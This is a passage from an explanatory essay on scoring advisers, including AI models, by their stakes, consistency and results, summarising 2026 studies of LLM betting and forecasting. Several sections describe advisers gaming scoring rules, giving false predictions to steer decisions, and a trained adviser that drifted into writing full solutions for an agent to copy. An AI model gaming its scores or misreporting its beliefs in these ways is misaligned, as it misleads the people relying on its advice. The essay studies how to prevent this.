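Kelly shares need more care to interpret, because the same share implies a different distance from the threshold depending on which side the adviser bets. Betting 12.5% of the bankroll on failing implies a 30% belief in failure, 10 points above the 20% threshold, while betting 12.5% on holding implies a 17.5% belief in failure, 2.5 points below it. The scorer also has to use the logarithm of the final bankroll, because an adviser scored on the average final bankroll would bet everything.

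With either kind of graded stake, the plant that can replace only one of its five vibrating pumps this week can start with the pump that drew the largest bet. A plant with different costs can also infer the risk from the stake and compare it with its own threshold. For example, a stake of 0.1 at a price of 0.2 implies a 30% risk, so a plant with a threshold of 40% should leave that pump alone.

In theory, such a stake is equivalent to a probability, so the scorer might as well ask for the probability. The case for stakes therefore has to be practical. A language model's bets might carry information that its stated percentages leave out, as its recommendations did in Yamin and colleagues' medical cases.

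### Profit is not accuracy

At a fixed price, an adviser can win money by exaggerating, so its winnings should be reported after the charge, even though winnings alone are easier to understand. Suppose the true risk is 30%, the price is 0.2, and an adviser that claims 60% buys 0.4 tickets. Each ticket gains 0.1 on average, so the adviser makes an average of 0.04 before the charge, although its estimate is further from the truth than the price was. After the charge of 0.08, it loses an average of 0.04.

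*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, by Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), shows that a bettor can size its bets by a formula that belongs to any proper scoring rule. Its profit at a fixed price is then its forecast's improvement on the price's score under that rule, plus a bonus for disagreeing with the price, which is never negative. The researchers simulated such bets for 18 AI models, using 94,453 forecasts on events from the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. With stakes based on the Brier score, one version of GPT-5.5 returned 16.8%. Its forecasts were less accurate than the market's prices, which lowered its return by 15.4 percentage points, but the bonus for disagreement added 32.2.

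Kelly stakes did badly on the same forecasts. Four of the five model versions in the main comparison lost essentially all their money, and the fifth made more than twelve times what it spent, with an enormous margin of error. The Kelly formula assumes the adviser's probability is correct, so a single overconfident estimate can cause a ruinous bet. The quadratic payoff is safer for a scorer who wants a readable record, because one bad bet on a pump can't wipe out the rest.

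### Stakes that don't reflect belief

All these formulas assume that the adviser wants a high average score or a high average logarithm, which isn't true of an adviser rewarded only for coming first. Suppose two advisers have one pump left to bet on, and the contract goes to whichever ends with more money. The leader has 300, the other has 100, and both think the pump has a 30% chance of failing. If both bet the Kelly share, the leader stays ahead whether or not the pump fails. If the trailing adviser instead bets all 100 on failure, it ends with 500 when the pump fails, against the leader's 450. This gives it a 30% chance of the contract instead of none, but its stake implies that it is certain the pump will fail, when it puts the risk at only 30%.

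A vendor can get a similar result by running a model several times and advertising the best run. In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), five models each bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro's best run gained 33.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's best gained 21.5%, but on average Gemini lost 66% and Claude lost 11%. Every model lost money on average, so none of those winning runs is good evidence of skill.

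Play money raises a more basic problem, because an adviser with no use for the coins loses nothing by staking them at random. Training a model on the payoff would give it an incentive to stake carefully. Describing the payoff in a prompt is less effective, since most models barely respond to penalties described that way. In KellyBench, nearly every model discussed Kelly betting in its reasoning, yet in 9 of the 25 runs the model used no principled method to size its bets, and in 7 it wrote code for Kelly stakes and never used it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct staking function but failed to call it. It then accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton, a stake that would wrongly suggest it was nearly certain of the result.

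Caution is harder to detect, because a cautious adviser can stake the same amount as a less confident one. Many bettors stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount to protect against errors in their own estimates. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) always stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who believes p and stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount bets the same as a full Kelly bettor who believes λp + (1 − λ)t. An adviser who puts the pump's risk at 60% and stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount therefore stakes 12.5% of its bankroll, the same as an adviser who puts the risk at 30% and stakes the full Kelly amount.

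A scorer who knows λ can undo the shrinkage, but λ may change. In one KellyBench run, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of losses, which would have made its later bets look less confident even if its beliefs had stayed the same. It is more reliable to ignore the formula, group past bets by size, and count how often the bets in each group won. This method needs many bets, and it works only if the adviser's caution stays about the same.

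### Betting on other models' answers

Todasco (2025) made a count of this kind in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) predicted whether each answer would be correct. In half of the runs, the predictors answered only yes or no. In the other half, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 "LLMCoin" on each prediction at even odds, starting with a million coins. Each condition had nine runs and a total of 5,400 predictions.

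| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

The predictors were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce in so few runs. But the bets let a reader tell the safer predictions from the riskier ones.

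With even odds, this is the linear payoff with a cap, under which stakes should reveal only which side the predictor favors. The stakes revealed more because the budget was limited. Each round had 150 predictions, and a million coins covers only ten maximum bets, so a predictor had to choose which predictions to bet more on. A budget therefore makes linear bets rank predictions by confidence. The stakes still can't be read as probabilities, because at even odds a stake near zero should mean a belief near 50%, and the smallest bets were right 74% of the time.

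The 99% figure also needs some discounting, because the predictors could afford larger bets in later rounds, when their predictions were better. They learned each round's results before the next, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the fourth. Meanwhile, their average bankroll at the start of a round rose from 1 million to 4.3 million. Comparing stakes within each round, as shares of the bankroll, would remove this effect. A predictor could also do well by simply betting more on the strong answering models, since four of the six were right at least 90% of the time.

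Of the 170 largest bets, 168 succeeded, which would put the true success rate above about 96% if the bets were independent. They weren't, because the same questions and models came up in every run. Two of Grok's three betting runs had identical accuracy in all four rounds. One Qwen run staked a single coin on every prediction in its first round, so its stakes in that round held no information. The pilot is decent evidence that these three models could sort easy predictions from hard ones by betting on them. But its questions had clear-cut answers, so it is weak evidence of how a model would bet on a pump.

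### Four agents at the World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI agents search the web before each of the 104 matches, give probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and bet up to $100 of virtual money at bookmakers' odds. The agents had the same favourite in 92% of matches but bet very differently.

| Agent | Bets | Average stake | Correlation of stake with confidence | Return |
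|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $61 | 0.85 | +10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | 0.54 | +3.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $27 | 0.53 | +8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −0.20 | −18.1% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that an agent's stakes rose in exact step with its confidence in the outcome it picked, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship. A Kelly bettor bases its stakes on its edge, which is its own probability minus the one the price implies. An 80% favourite isn't worth a large bet if the bookmaker also gives it 80%. Ding and colleagues describe Grok's pattern as Kelly-like, but its stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with its edge. Claude's negative correlation between stakes and confidence isn't necessarily a mistake, because an underdog can be a good bet at long enough odds. Claude bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time,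 though most of those bets lost. Gemini tended to bet close to the maximum, which is what a risk-neutral bettor with an edge should do under a capped linear payoff.

This distinction doesn't matter for pumps at a single plant, because every ticket costs 0.2, so an adviser's belief that a pump will fail and its edge on that bet always differ by that amount. A habit like Grok's would still rank the plant's pumps usefully. It would go wrong for an adviser who serves plants with different costs, because the largest bets would go to the pumps most likely to fail, even at plants where replacing them would be too expensive to be worthwhile.

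A hundred matches are enough to show that the agents staked differently. With a 95% margin of error, the correlation between stake and confidence is between about 0.8 and 0.9 for Grok, and between about −0.4 and 0 for Claude. The correlation between Grok's stakes and its edge could easily be zero. The returns are much less conclusive. Claude won about a third of its 73 bets, and with so few bets at such odds, luck alone would typically move the return by 17 percentage points or more. Favourites also did unusually well in this tournament. Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have returned 10%, about the same as Grok, without any forecasting.

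### Bets that lose whatever happens

A scorer can check whether an adviser's probabilities are consistent without waiting for any outcomes. Suppose the adviser says in one conversation that the pump has a 30% chance of failing within six weeks. In two others, it gives a 10% chance for the first three weeks and 12% for the last three. The chances for the two halves should add up to 30%, but they add up to 22%. If the adviser will trade tickets at its own probabilities, the scorer can buy one for each half for 0.22 in total and sell it one for the whole period for 0.30. The payouts cancel regardless of whether or when the pump fails, so the scorer keeps 0.08. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities contradict each other.

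The contradiction greatly affects stakes, because a stake depends on the gap between the belief and the price. At a price of 0.2, a belief of 30% means a stake of 0.1 and a belief of 22% means a stake of 0.02, so the adviser's bet would change fivefold depending on how the scorer asked the question.

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published *Dutch Books for Language Models*, which measures how common such contradictions are. They gave 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, putting each question in a separate conversation. A program then searched for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for the two combined. Buying a third of a ticket on each part and selling a third of a ticket on the whole earns 0.011 whatever the next day's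 return is.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so randomness wasn't the main cause of its contradictions. Adding irrelevant remarks to the question made them worse, and some remarks raised the guaranteed profit tenfold. "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a gut feeling of 70% raised it the most. A worried plant manager's remarks could distort an adviser's stakes in the same way.

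Since this test needs no outcomes, it can tell models apart with far fewer cases than a betting record can. With 100 combinations of stock and date, Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by their guaranteed losses, but only 32 by their Brier scores. Models with fewer contradictions also tended to be more accurate. All of these results come from one kind of question about stock returns.

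A scorer can run the same test on stakes by converting each one into the belief it implies and checking whether the beliefs are consistent. The scorer should ask each question in a fresh conversation, because GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared when the model saw all 14 questions at once. An adviser could also easily fake consistency by giving every pump a 20% chance of failing, split evenly between the first three weeks and the last three. No one could build a Dutch book against this adviser, and at a price of 0.2 it would never stake anything.

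## Scoring advice by what happens when it is followed

In the example so far, engineers have taken apart every pump the plant removed, so the scorer has always learned whether it would have failed. Suppose instead that the plant scraps its old pumps unopened. When the adviser says "leave it", the scorer will still know by the next shutdown how that turned out, but when it says "replace it", the scorer will never learn whether the old pump would have held. A lot of real advice has this problem, since someone who turns down a job, for example, never finds out how it would have gone.

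The two-error score can't be used for these cases, because it penalizes needless replacements and the scorer can no longer tell which ones were needless. Leaving these cases out would be worse, because an adviser that recommended replacing every pump would then have a perfect record, while one that sometimes recommended leaving a pump in place would get a regret of 40 whenever such a pump failed.

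The earlier schemes therefore work only if the advice does not change what the scorer observes. Weather forecasts usually meet this condition. In the running example of *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, a mayor uses a forecast to choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and can see whether it rained either way. Advice about the pump no longer meets the condition if the plant scraps the pump.

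If the plant can still open some of the old pumps, it should inspect a random sample. It could open a tenth of those it removes and count each result ten times. A needless replacement then has a regret of 100 if engineers inspect the pump and 0 if they don't, which still averages 10. The sample has to be random because if engineers open only the pumps that look worn, most of the replacements they check will turn out to be justified, and the adviser will look better than it is. Della Penna lists audits, proxies and reports from other advisers as possible substitutes for a directly verified outcome. Without such evidence, the scorer has only the result of whatever the plant did.

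### Accuracy can reward the wrong advice

One idea is to ask the adviser what will happen if the plant follows its advice, and to score that prediction. It helps to reverse the Brier score so that higher is better, by subtracting the squared gaps for "failure" and "no failure" from 1.

If a pump has a 5% risk of failure, leaving it has an expected cost of 2.5 and replacing it costs 10, so leaving it is clearly better. An adviser who recommends leaving it, and honestly predicts a 5% chance of failure, expects a score of 0.905. An adviser who recommends replacing it can predict with certainty that the new pump won't fail, and scores 1. In general, honest advice to leave a pump with risk p has an expected score of 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is below 1 unless the adviser is certain. An adviser who wants a high score will therefore recommend replacing every pump that might fail.

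Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives a more extreme case. If the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, an honest prediction about it has an expected score of 0.1, while an honest prediction about an action that always leads to the same bad outcome scores 1.

An adviser that only makes predictions can also steer the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the decision maker takes the better action and the adviser's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the other one and the adviser's expected score rises to −0.56, because an outcome with a 25% chance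 is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

Paying advisers for improving on earlier forecasts doesn't solve the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in whichever of solar or wind energy looks more likely to make a profit. Earlier forecasts put the chances at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last adviser to report agrees about wind but gives solar only 1/3. The company pays for improvement on the previous forecast, measured by the quadratic score used above. It pays only for forecasts about the project it chooses, since it will never see how the other would have done.

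If the adviser is honest, the company chooses wind. The adviser hasn't changed the wind forecast, so it earns nothing. If it claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, where the earlier forecast has a large error for the adviser to correct. Given what the adviser believes, its own solar forecast has an expected score of 5/9 and the earlier one 3/9, so it expects to earn 2/9 by lying. The company then has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5, and nobody tests the false claim about wind.

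### Going against the advice at random

Chen and colleagues' first remedy is for the decision maker to give every action some chance of being chosen, and to divide the score by that chance. If the company takes action a with probability r, the adviser's score for its prediction about a is

(1/r) × the usual score.

The adviser receives this with probability r, so the two factors cancel. The adviser's expected total is the same as if the company tried every action and scored every prediction, and the adviser can't raise it by influencing the choice. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions if each one might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for proportionately more.

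They also prove that a market of advisers needs the randomness. If the company never takes a particular action, two advisers who disagree only about that action have the same best report, so at least one of them has no strict incentive to be honest. The randomness is also needed with a single adviser, except in rare cases.

The same weighting also fixes the two-error score for scrapped pumps. Suppose the plant goes against the advice for one pump in 20, chosen at random, and scores only the pumps that stay in service. When a pump stays in service despite the advice to replace it, the scorer multiplies the regret by 20. If the pump then holds, the regret of 10 becomes 200. For a pump with that advice, the chance of being kept and holding is (1 − p)/20, so the average regret is 10 × (1 − p), the same as inspection would have given.

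Randomizing costs the plant little when the decision is close. Replacing 100 pumps that each have a 30% risk of failure costs 1,000, and leaving five of them in service at random raises the expected cost to 1,025. If each pump's risk is 90%, leaving five in service raises it to 1,175. The plant can set the randomization probabilities after it sees the advice, so it could experiment more on close decisions than on clear ones.

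The larger drawback is noise. For pumps with a 30% risk, the scorer needs about 64 times as many cases as with inspection to estimate the adviser's average regret equally precisely. Going against the advice for one pump in 100 costs less per pump, but the scorer then needs about 330 times as many cases as with inspection. For a given precision, the plant pays about the same for the experiment either way.

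Hudson's more basic objection is that people often can't commit to doing something they believe is very bad. A manager who thinks that a pump will almost certainly fail won't leave it running because a random number generator picked that option, and an adviser who knows this has no reason to expect its advice to be tested. The method suits simulations, where a bad action harms nobody. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses inverse weighting to score learning agents. Hudson notes that even in simulations, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

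### Paying a share of the result

Chen and colleagues' second remedy is to stop asking for predictions. The company asks one adviser what to do, follows the advice, and pays the adviser a percentage of the profit. The adviser then gains from whatever is best for the company, and the company never has to take an action it thinks is bad.

For the pump, the plant could pay a fee of 0.50 minus 1% of its costs.

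| Advice | Pump holds | Pump fails if left | Expected pay at 5% risk | Expected pay at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0.50 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.35 |
| Replace it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The adviser does best by saying "leave it" when the risk is below 20% and "replace it" when it is above. The scorer only needs to know what the plant spent. This works because the adviser can't affect what the best choice in hindsight would have cost. Advice that minimizes the expected cost therefore also minimizes the expected regret, even though nobody can calculate the regret of a particular replacement.

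Chen and colleagues define a recommendation rule as a score under which the adviser always does best by recommending the action the decision maker prefers, and they prove when such a rule exists. The decision maker must be able to number each gamble over outcomes, with higher numbers for better gambles, so that a mixture of two gambles never gets more than the weighted average of their numbers. In mathematical terms, the preferences need a convex representation that also meets a technical condition on its slopes. Anyone who maximizes an expected value meets these requirements, because a mixture then gets exactly the weighted average.

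A manager might prefer tossing a coin to decide which of two workers gets an unpleasant shift over assigning it to either one directly. No payment based on the outcome can give an adviser a strict reason to recommend the toss, because the adviser's expected pay from the toss is an average of its expected pay from the two assignments and so can't exceed the higher of them.

### What else a share can reveal

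A plant might also want to know what the adviser expects to happen. Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how much of this it can learn without making the advice worse. Here, utility means the value the decision maker puts on an outcome. For the plant, this is the negative of its cost.

They show that a proper score must be a linear function of the decision maker's utility. At a risk of 20%, leaving the pump and replacing it both have an expected cost of 10, so the adviser must expect the same pay for recommending either. If it expected even slightly more for replacing, it would still recommend replacing at risks just below 20%, when leaving is better. The pay for a certain cost of 10 must therefore equal 80% of the pay for a cost of 0 plus 20% of the pay for a cost of 50. The same argument applies to any other replacement price and its matching risk, so all the payments lie on one line.

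A contract that limits the adviser's losses breaks this rule. Suppose the plant deducts 1% of its costs from the fee but caps the deduction at 0.20. A failed pump then costs the adviser only twice as much as a replacement, so the adviser does best by saying "leave it" whenever the risk of failure is below 50%.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that the plant can give the adviser a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected utility, but nothing more. It can't also reward accurate predictions of the spread of results or the chance of a particular accident. If two actions were equally good on average, such a reward would lead the adviser to recommend the more predictable one, even if it became slightly worse on average. For a pump that stays in service, the plant can work out the risk from the expected utility because there are only two outcomes. An expected cost of 2.5 means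 a 5% risk. For a pump that the plant replaces, the expected cost is 10 whatever the risk, so the plant learns only that the adviser thought the risk was above 20%.

The plant can get the adviser to reveal the expected utility by selling it shares in the result at a rising price. The result is worth 1 if the plant leaves the pump and it holds, 0 if the plant leaves it and it fails, and 0.8 if the plant replaces it. The price starts at zero and rises in proportion to the amount bought, so an adviser who already owns half a share pays at a rate of 0.5 per share for more. The adviser buys until the price reaches what it expects a share to be worth. At a 5% risk of failure, it recommends leaving the pump and buys 0.95 of a share, for an expected gain of about 0.45. If it recommended a replacement, it would buy 0.8 of a share and gain 0.32. This is the quadratic payoff from the betting scheme,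 with the plant's result in place of the pump's failure. The price schedule has to be the same for every action, or the adviser will recommend the one with the cheapest shares.

With several advisers, there must also be no way for any of them to profit from a bad result whenever the others' reports leave open which action is best. In terms of shares, nobody may sell short. The tickets in the betting scheme paid out if the pump failed, and they were safe because the plant inspected every pump. If tickets on scrapped pumps become void, an adviser who puts the risk at 90% does best by buying tickets and telling the plant to leave the pump running.

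The plant also can't pay advisers according to how much they changed its mind, though paying this way is one of the attractions of an ordinary prediction market. Two pieces of evidence that lead an adviser to expect the same results must earn it the same pay, even if one overturns the plant's decision and the other changes nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each adviser's share beforehand, according to how useful its information is likely to be.

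### Advisers with interests of their own

The share rule assumes that the adviser cares only about its pay. Suppose the adviser belongs to a vendor who earns 3 on every new pump, and the plant charges the vendor 10% of the plant's costs. Replacing a pump earns the vendor 3 and costs it 1, while leaving the old pump in place earns nothing and may cost it 5. The vendor will therefore recommend replacement however low the risk of failure.

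*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* handles such cases with a compensation rule, which pays a proper score minus whatever the adviser gains from the decision. In its example, the forecaster is related to the owner of a banquet hall and may get a kickback if the mayor holds a ceremony there. The paper proves that every proper payment to such an adviser has this form. For the vendor, the plant deducts 3 whenever it replaces a pump, which restores the threshold of 20%. The plant doesn't have to reveal how it makes decisions, as long as it promises to deduct whatever the vendor gains from them.

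The vendor may then prefer to say nothing. If the plant would replace the pump without any advice, the vendor earns 3 by staying silent, so the plant has to offer at least that much on average to get an honest answer. When an adviser's interests strongly conflict with the plant's, the required payment can be more than the advice is worth. The paper recommends advisers who have little at stake, whose interests are close to the decision maker's, or who have to give a forecast anyway, such as employees.

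The plant also has to know how large the adviser's interest is. If it can narrow each of the adviser's possible gains to a range of width δ and always deducts the same point in the range, such as the middle, a lie can earn the adviser at most δ. The damage this does depends on the size of the adviser's share. Suppose the vendor earns 4 per pump and the plant deducts 3. With a 10% share, the remaining 1 cancels the vendor's part of the replacement cost, so the vendor still recommends replacing every pump with any risk. With a 50% share, the vendor's threshold for recommending replacement falls only from 20% to 16%.

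Wüthrich, York and Parkes prove in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that some manipulation is unavoidable when advisers have interests of this kind and the budget is limited. In the worst case, the gap between the decision based on the advisers' reports and the one based on their honest beliefs grows at least in proportion to their interests divided by the budget. A city that averages experts' views on flood barriers can reduce the gap by consulting more experts, but each then has less reason to work hard on the forecast. Bribes are easier to deal with than interests that an adviser already has. The paper also shows that if the city's budget is large enough, a construction company would have to pay the experts more in bribes than it stood to gain.

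### Using two advisers

Managers of a plant who want both good advice and a full forecast can give the two jobs to different advisers. A recommender says what to do and receives a share of the result. A forecaster then predicts what will happen if the managers follow that recommendation, and receives a Brier score. Oesterheld and Conitzer include this arrangement in an example where the recommender knows the best action and the decision maker always follows it. Rewarding the forecaster for accuracy is safe because the forecaster has no influence over what the managers do.

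This is safe only if the manager decides before seeing the forecast. If the forecaster reports a 60% chance of failure and the manager then replaces the pump, the forecaster again earns a perfect score for an easy prediction. The manager can therefore use the forecast only for planning, such as having a repair crew ready.

Hudson's method lets the decision maker use the forecasts. Two advisers each predict the result of every action. After the decision maker acts, each adviser receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. Steering the decision towards a predictable action raises both accuracy scores by the same amount, so neither adviser gains. When the advisers disagree about an action, the decision maker believes the more favourable prediction, which stops one adviser from blocking a good action with false warnings.

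Suppose both advisers believe a pump has a 5% risk, but one claims 60% to get the pump replaced. The plant believes the other adviser and leaves the pump in service. The liar's expected accuracy score is 0.30 and the honest adviser's is 0.905, so the liar loses 0.605 to the honest adviser. If both claim 60%, the plant replaces the pump and both get zero, but either could then gain 0.605 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports that no adviser can gain by changing alone, the decision maker takes its preferred action and both advisers predict its outcome honestly. They have no reason to lie about the other actions, but no strict reason to be accurate about them either.

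The proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. In the solar and wind example, if one adviser believes that solar has a 2/3 chance of a profit and the other correctly believes 1/3, the company goes by the more favourable prediction and invests in solar, the worse project, even though the better-informed adviser reports honestly and earns its 2/9. Two copies of one model with the same data come closer to meeting the assumption, but they will also share the same mistakes, and the relative score gives them no reason to correct those.

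Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, extend the idea to the choice of which outcomes an adviser should mention. In their example, a company is choosing between its old software and an update, and values four outcomes at 10 (exceeds target), 9 (meets target), 5 (minor failure) and 0 (major failure). Given all four probabilities, the company expects 7.6 from the old system and 7.45 from the update, so it keeps the old one. If the adviser gives accurate probabilities but combines the two kinds of failure, and the company splits that probability evenly between them, it expects 7.1 from the old system and 7.8 from the update, so it installs the update.

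No score for a single adviser can reliably prevent this, because the company can't tell a harmless summary from one that hides something important. Hudson and colleagues instead let a second adviser split the categories further. If the extra detail changes the decision, the second adviser gains points and the first loses them, so the first does best by giving the simplest summary that leads to a decision no further detail would change. Pump advice needs the same check, since "it may fail" can cover both a slow leak and a flooded basement.

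### An adviser trained on results

Developers have started to train AI advisers on the results of their advice. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that amounts to a share rule in which success is worth 1 and failure 0. A small model, Qwen3-4B, advised an AI agent partway through a task. It wrote 16 different pieces of advice for the same point in the task, and the agent continued from there separately with each. Training then made the adviser more likely to give the advice that had led to success. Nobody labelled any advice as good or bad, and the agent never changed.

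On questions that required combining facts from several supplied passages, the agent succeeded 21.6% of the time alone, 23.3% with the untrained adviser and 46.9% with the trained one. The trained adviser also helped agents it had not trained with. Kimi K3, a much larger model, improved from 38.6% to 51.0%, while advice from untrained models lowered its score. Gains in other tests were less consistent. An adviser trained on Wikipedia searches raised another model's success at retail customer service from 50.3% to 58.1%, but added less than one point to that model's score on the Wikipedia questions.

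This is good evidence that results alone can teach an adviser to be useful. But after a few hundred training steps on mathematics problems, the adviser that Polezhaev and colleagues trained increasingly wrote out whole solutions for the agent to copy. A correct solution that the agent always copies succeeds every time, so no hint can score higher. That suits a user who wants the right answer, but not one who hoped to learn something or to make the final decision. The share rule rewards whatever the stated result includes, and here the result didn't include the agent doing its own reasoning.

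The researchers could also restart a task from the same point and see how 16 pieces of advice turned out, which the plant can't do with a pump.

### Luck, execution and the value of a result

Each pump gives only one result, so luck matters a lot. At a 30% risk, "leave it" is the worse advice, but the pump holds 70% of the time and the adviser then earns 0.50 instead of 0.40. An adviser who always leaves such pumps costs the plant 5 more per pump on average than one who always replaces them. That difference would take about 84 pumps to reach twice its margin of random error. Noise matters less in training, which averages over a huge number of cases. Polezhaev and colleagues got similar final results whether they judged each piece of advice by one continuation or by five.

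Averaging doesn't correct for differences between the advisers' pumps. If 5% of one plant's pumps would fail, an adviser who always says "leave it" costs the plant 2.5 per pump. If half of another plant's pumps would fail, even a perfect adviser costs 5. Ranking by cost would put the unskilled adviser first, and an adviser who can choose its customers will look for plants with new pumps. A fair comparison assigns pumps to advisers at random, or gives both advisers the same pumps and randomly chooses whose advice the plant follows.

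The result also depends on who carries out the advice. Suppose the plant's fitters damage one new pump in ten, at a cost of 30. Replacing a pump then costs 13 on average, and the threshold rises to 26%. An adviser on a share rule has a reason to learn this and change its advice, which helps the plant. But its average cost will look worse than that of an equally good adviser at a plant with careful fitters. Polezhaev and colleagues found a similar effect on a web research test, where the smaller agent gained most from advice to search for something specific and the larger one from advice to stop searching and answer.

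The payment has to allow for managers who don't always follow advice. Suppose the plant pays only when the manager does as the adviser says, and the manager accepts "leave it" 90% of the time but "replace it" only 60% of the time. At a 30% risk, the adviser's expected payment is 0.315 for "leave it" and 0.24 for "replace it", so it says "leave it" even though "replace it" is the better advice. If the plant pays on the final result whether or not the manager followed the advice, the expected payments become 0.355 and 0.38, and the better advice pays more again.

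The scoring rules so far assume that the plant and the adviser agree on what a result is worth. If the 50 for a failure covers repairs and lost production but not the risk of injury, the adviser will leave too many pumps running and still get an excellent score. Hudson considers this a serious weakness of the share rule, because people find it hard to state everything they care about, and some outcomes could change what they want or their ability to report it honestly. Joint scores don't require the decision maker to value results, but they do require comparing whole forecasts, which can be just as hard. With a share rule, the plant only has to value the result that occurs, and it can do so afterwards, as long as the adviser can't influence the valuation.

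## Scoring a long record of advice as a portfolio

Since luck can decide any single result, a scorer has to combine many results into one figure. Investment researchers have done this since the early 1930s. They turn each piece of advice into an implied position, a holding that gains or loses money as prices move, and calculate what someone who followed all the advice would have earned.

### From calls to returns

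The scorer should settle the whole procedure before looking at any prices.

1. Map each call to a position. "Buy" becomes a long position, which gains when the price rises. "Sell" becomes either a short position, which gains when the price falls, or no position at all ("out").
2. Set the size. The simplest choice is the same amount of money for every call. The scorer can also vary it with the strength of the wording, using numerical codes for buy, hold and sell, or use Kelly stakes if the adviser gives probabilities.
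3. Set the holding period and the exit, such as 20 trading days, or until the adviser changes its view of the stock.
4. Subtract a benchmark, which is what the same money would have earned without the advice.
5. Adjust for market risk.
6. Subtract trading costs. If each purchase and later sale costs 0.2%, an adviser who recommends a different stock every week costs its followers about 10% a year.

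"Out" needs a definition. If it means cash, an adviser with no opinion falls behind whenever the market rises. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli, 2026) describes a system that instead moves money into a portfolio that ignores predictions but stays fully invested in stocks when the evidence for a prediction is too weak. That portfolio is also the benchmark, so abstaining scores zero.

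The risk adjustment splits a position's return into two parts:

return = α + β × market return + random error.

Beta (β) is how far the position tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and alpha (α) is the average return that market movements don't explain. Suppose a recommended stock usually moves 1.6% for every 1% move in the market. If the market gains 5% and the stock gains 8%, the market's move explains the whole gain, so the alpha is zero. Subtracting the market's return would leave 3%, which could be mistaken for skill. The scorer can't separate alpha from beta using one call, so they estimate both from the whole record.

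### Cowles and the forecasters

*Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?* (Cowles, 1933) scored 24 financial publications on their forecasts from January 1928 to June 1932. As a group, they did 4% a year worse than the average random performance, according to a passage quoted on the blog The Irrelevant Investor. Cowles also generated 24 imaginary records at random. The best real forecaster did no better than the best imaginary one, and the worst real forecasters tended to lose more than the worst imaginary ones.

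In *Stock Market Forecasting*, Cowles (1944) extended 11 of the records, some as far as July 1943, and explained the method. Two readers independently graded how bullish or bearish each forecast was, and Cowles averaged their grades. The follower held all of their money in stocks after a fully bullish forecast, half after a doubtful one, and none after a fully bearish one. Each forecast stood until the next one appeared. The benchmark kept half of its money in stocks throughout.

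In Cowles's made-up example, the market rises 20% in the first week and 25% in the second. A forecaster who is fully bullish in the first week and fully bearish in the second turns 1 into 1.20. The benchmark gains half as much as the market each week and grows to 1.10 × 1.125 = 1.2375, so the forecaster ends about 3% behind despite being right in the first week.

The 11 forecasters beat this benchmark by an average of 0.2% a year. The best was 6.02% a year ahead and the worst 5.62% behind, a spread Cowles thought luck could explain. Of their 6,904 forecasts, 4,712 were bullish and 1,085 bearish, although the market fell for more than half of the period and ended a third lower. As a group they were right in every rising market and wrong in every falling one, the same record an adviser would get by always saying "buy". Cowles suspected that optimistic forecasters keep more subscribers because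 readers prefer good news.

Cowles then took the best of the 11 records and traced it back to 1903. Following it for those 40 years would have earned 14.2% a year, against 10.9% for holding the stocks in the Dow Jones industrial average. This is better evidence than the 6.02%, because he had picked the forecaster for its results after 1927, so the earlier years were a fresh test. The test is still imperfect, because a service with a terrible record before 1928 might not have survived for him to study.

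### Hamilton's editorials, scored twice

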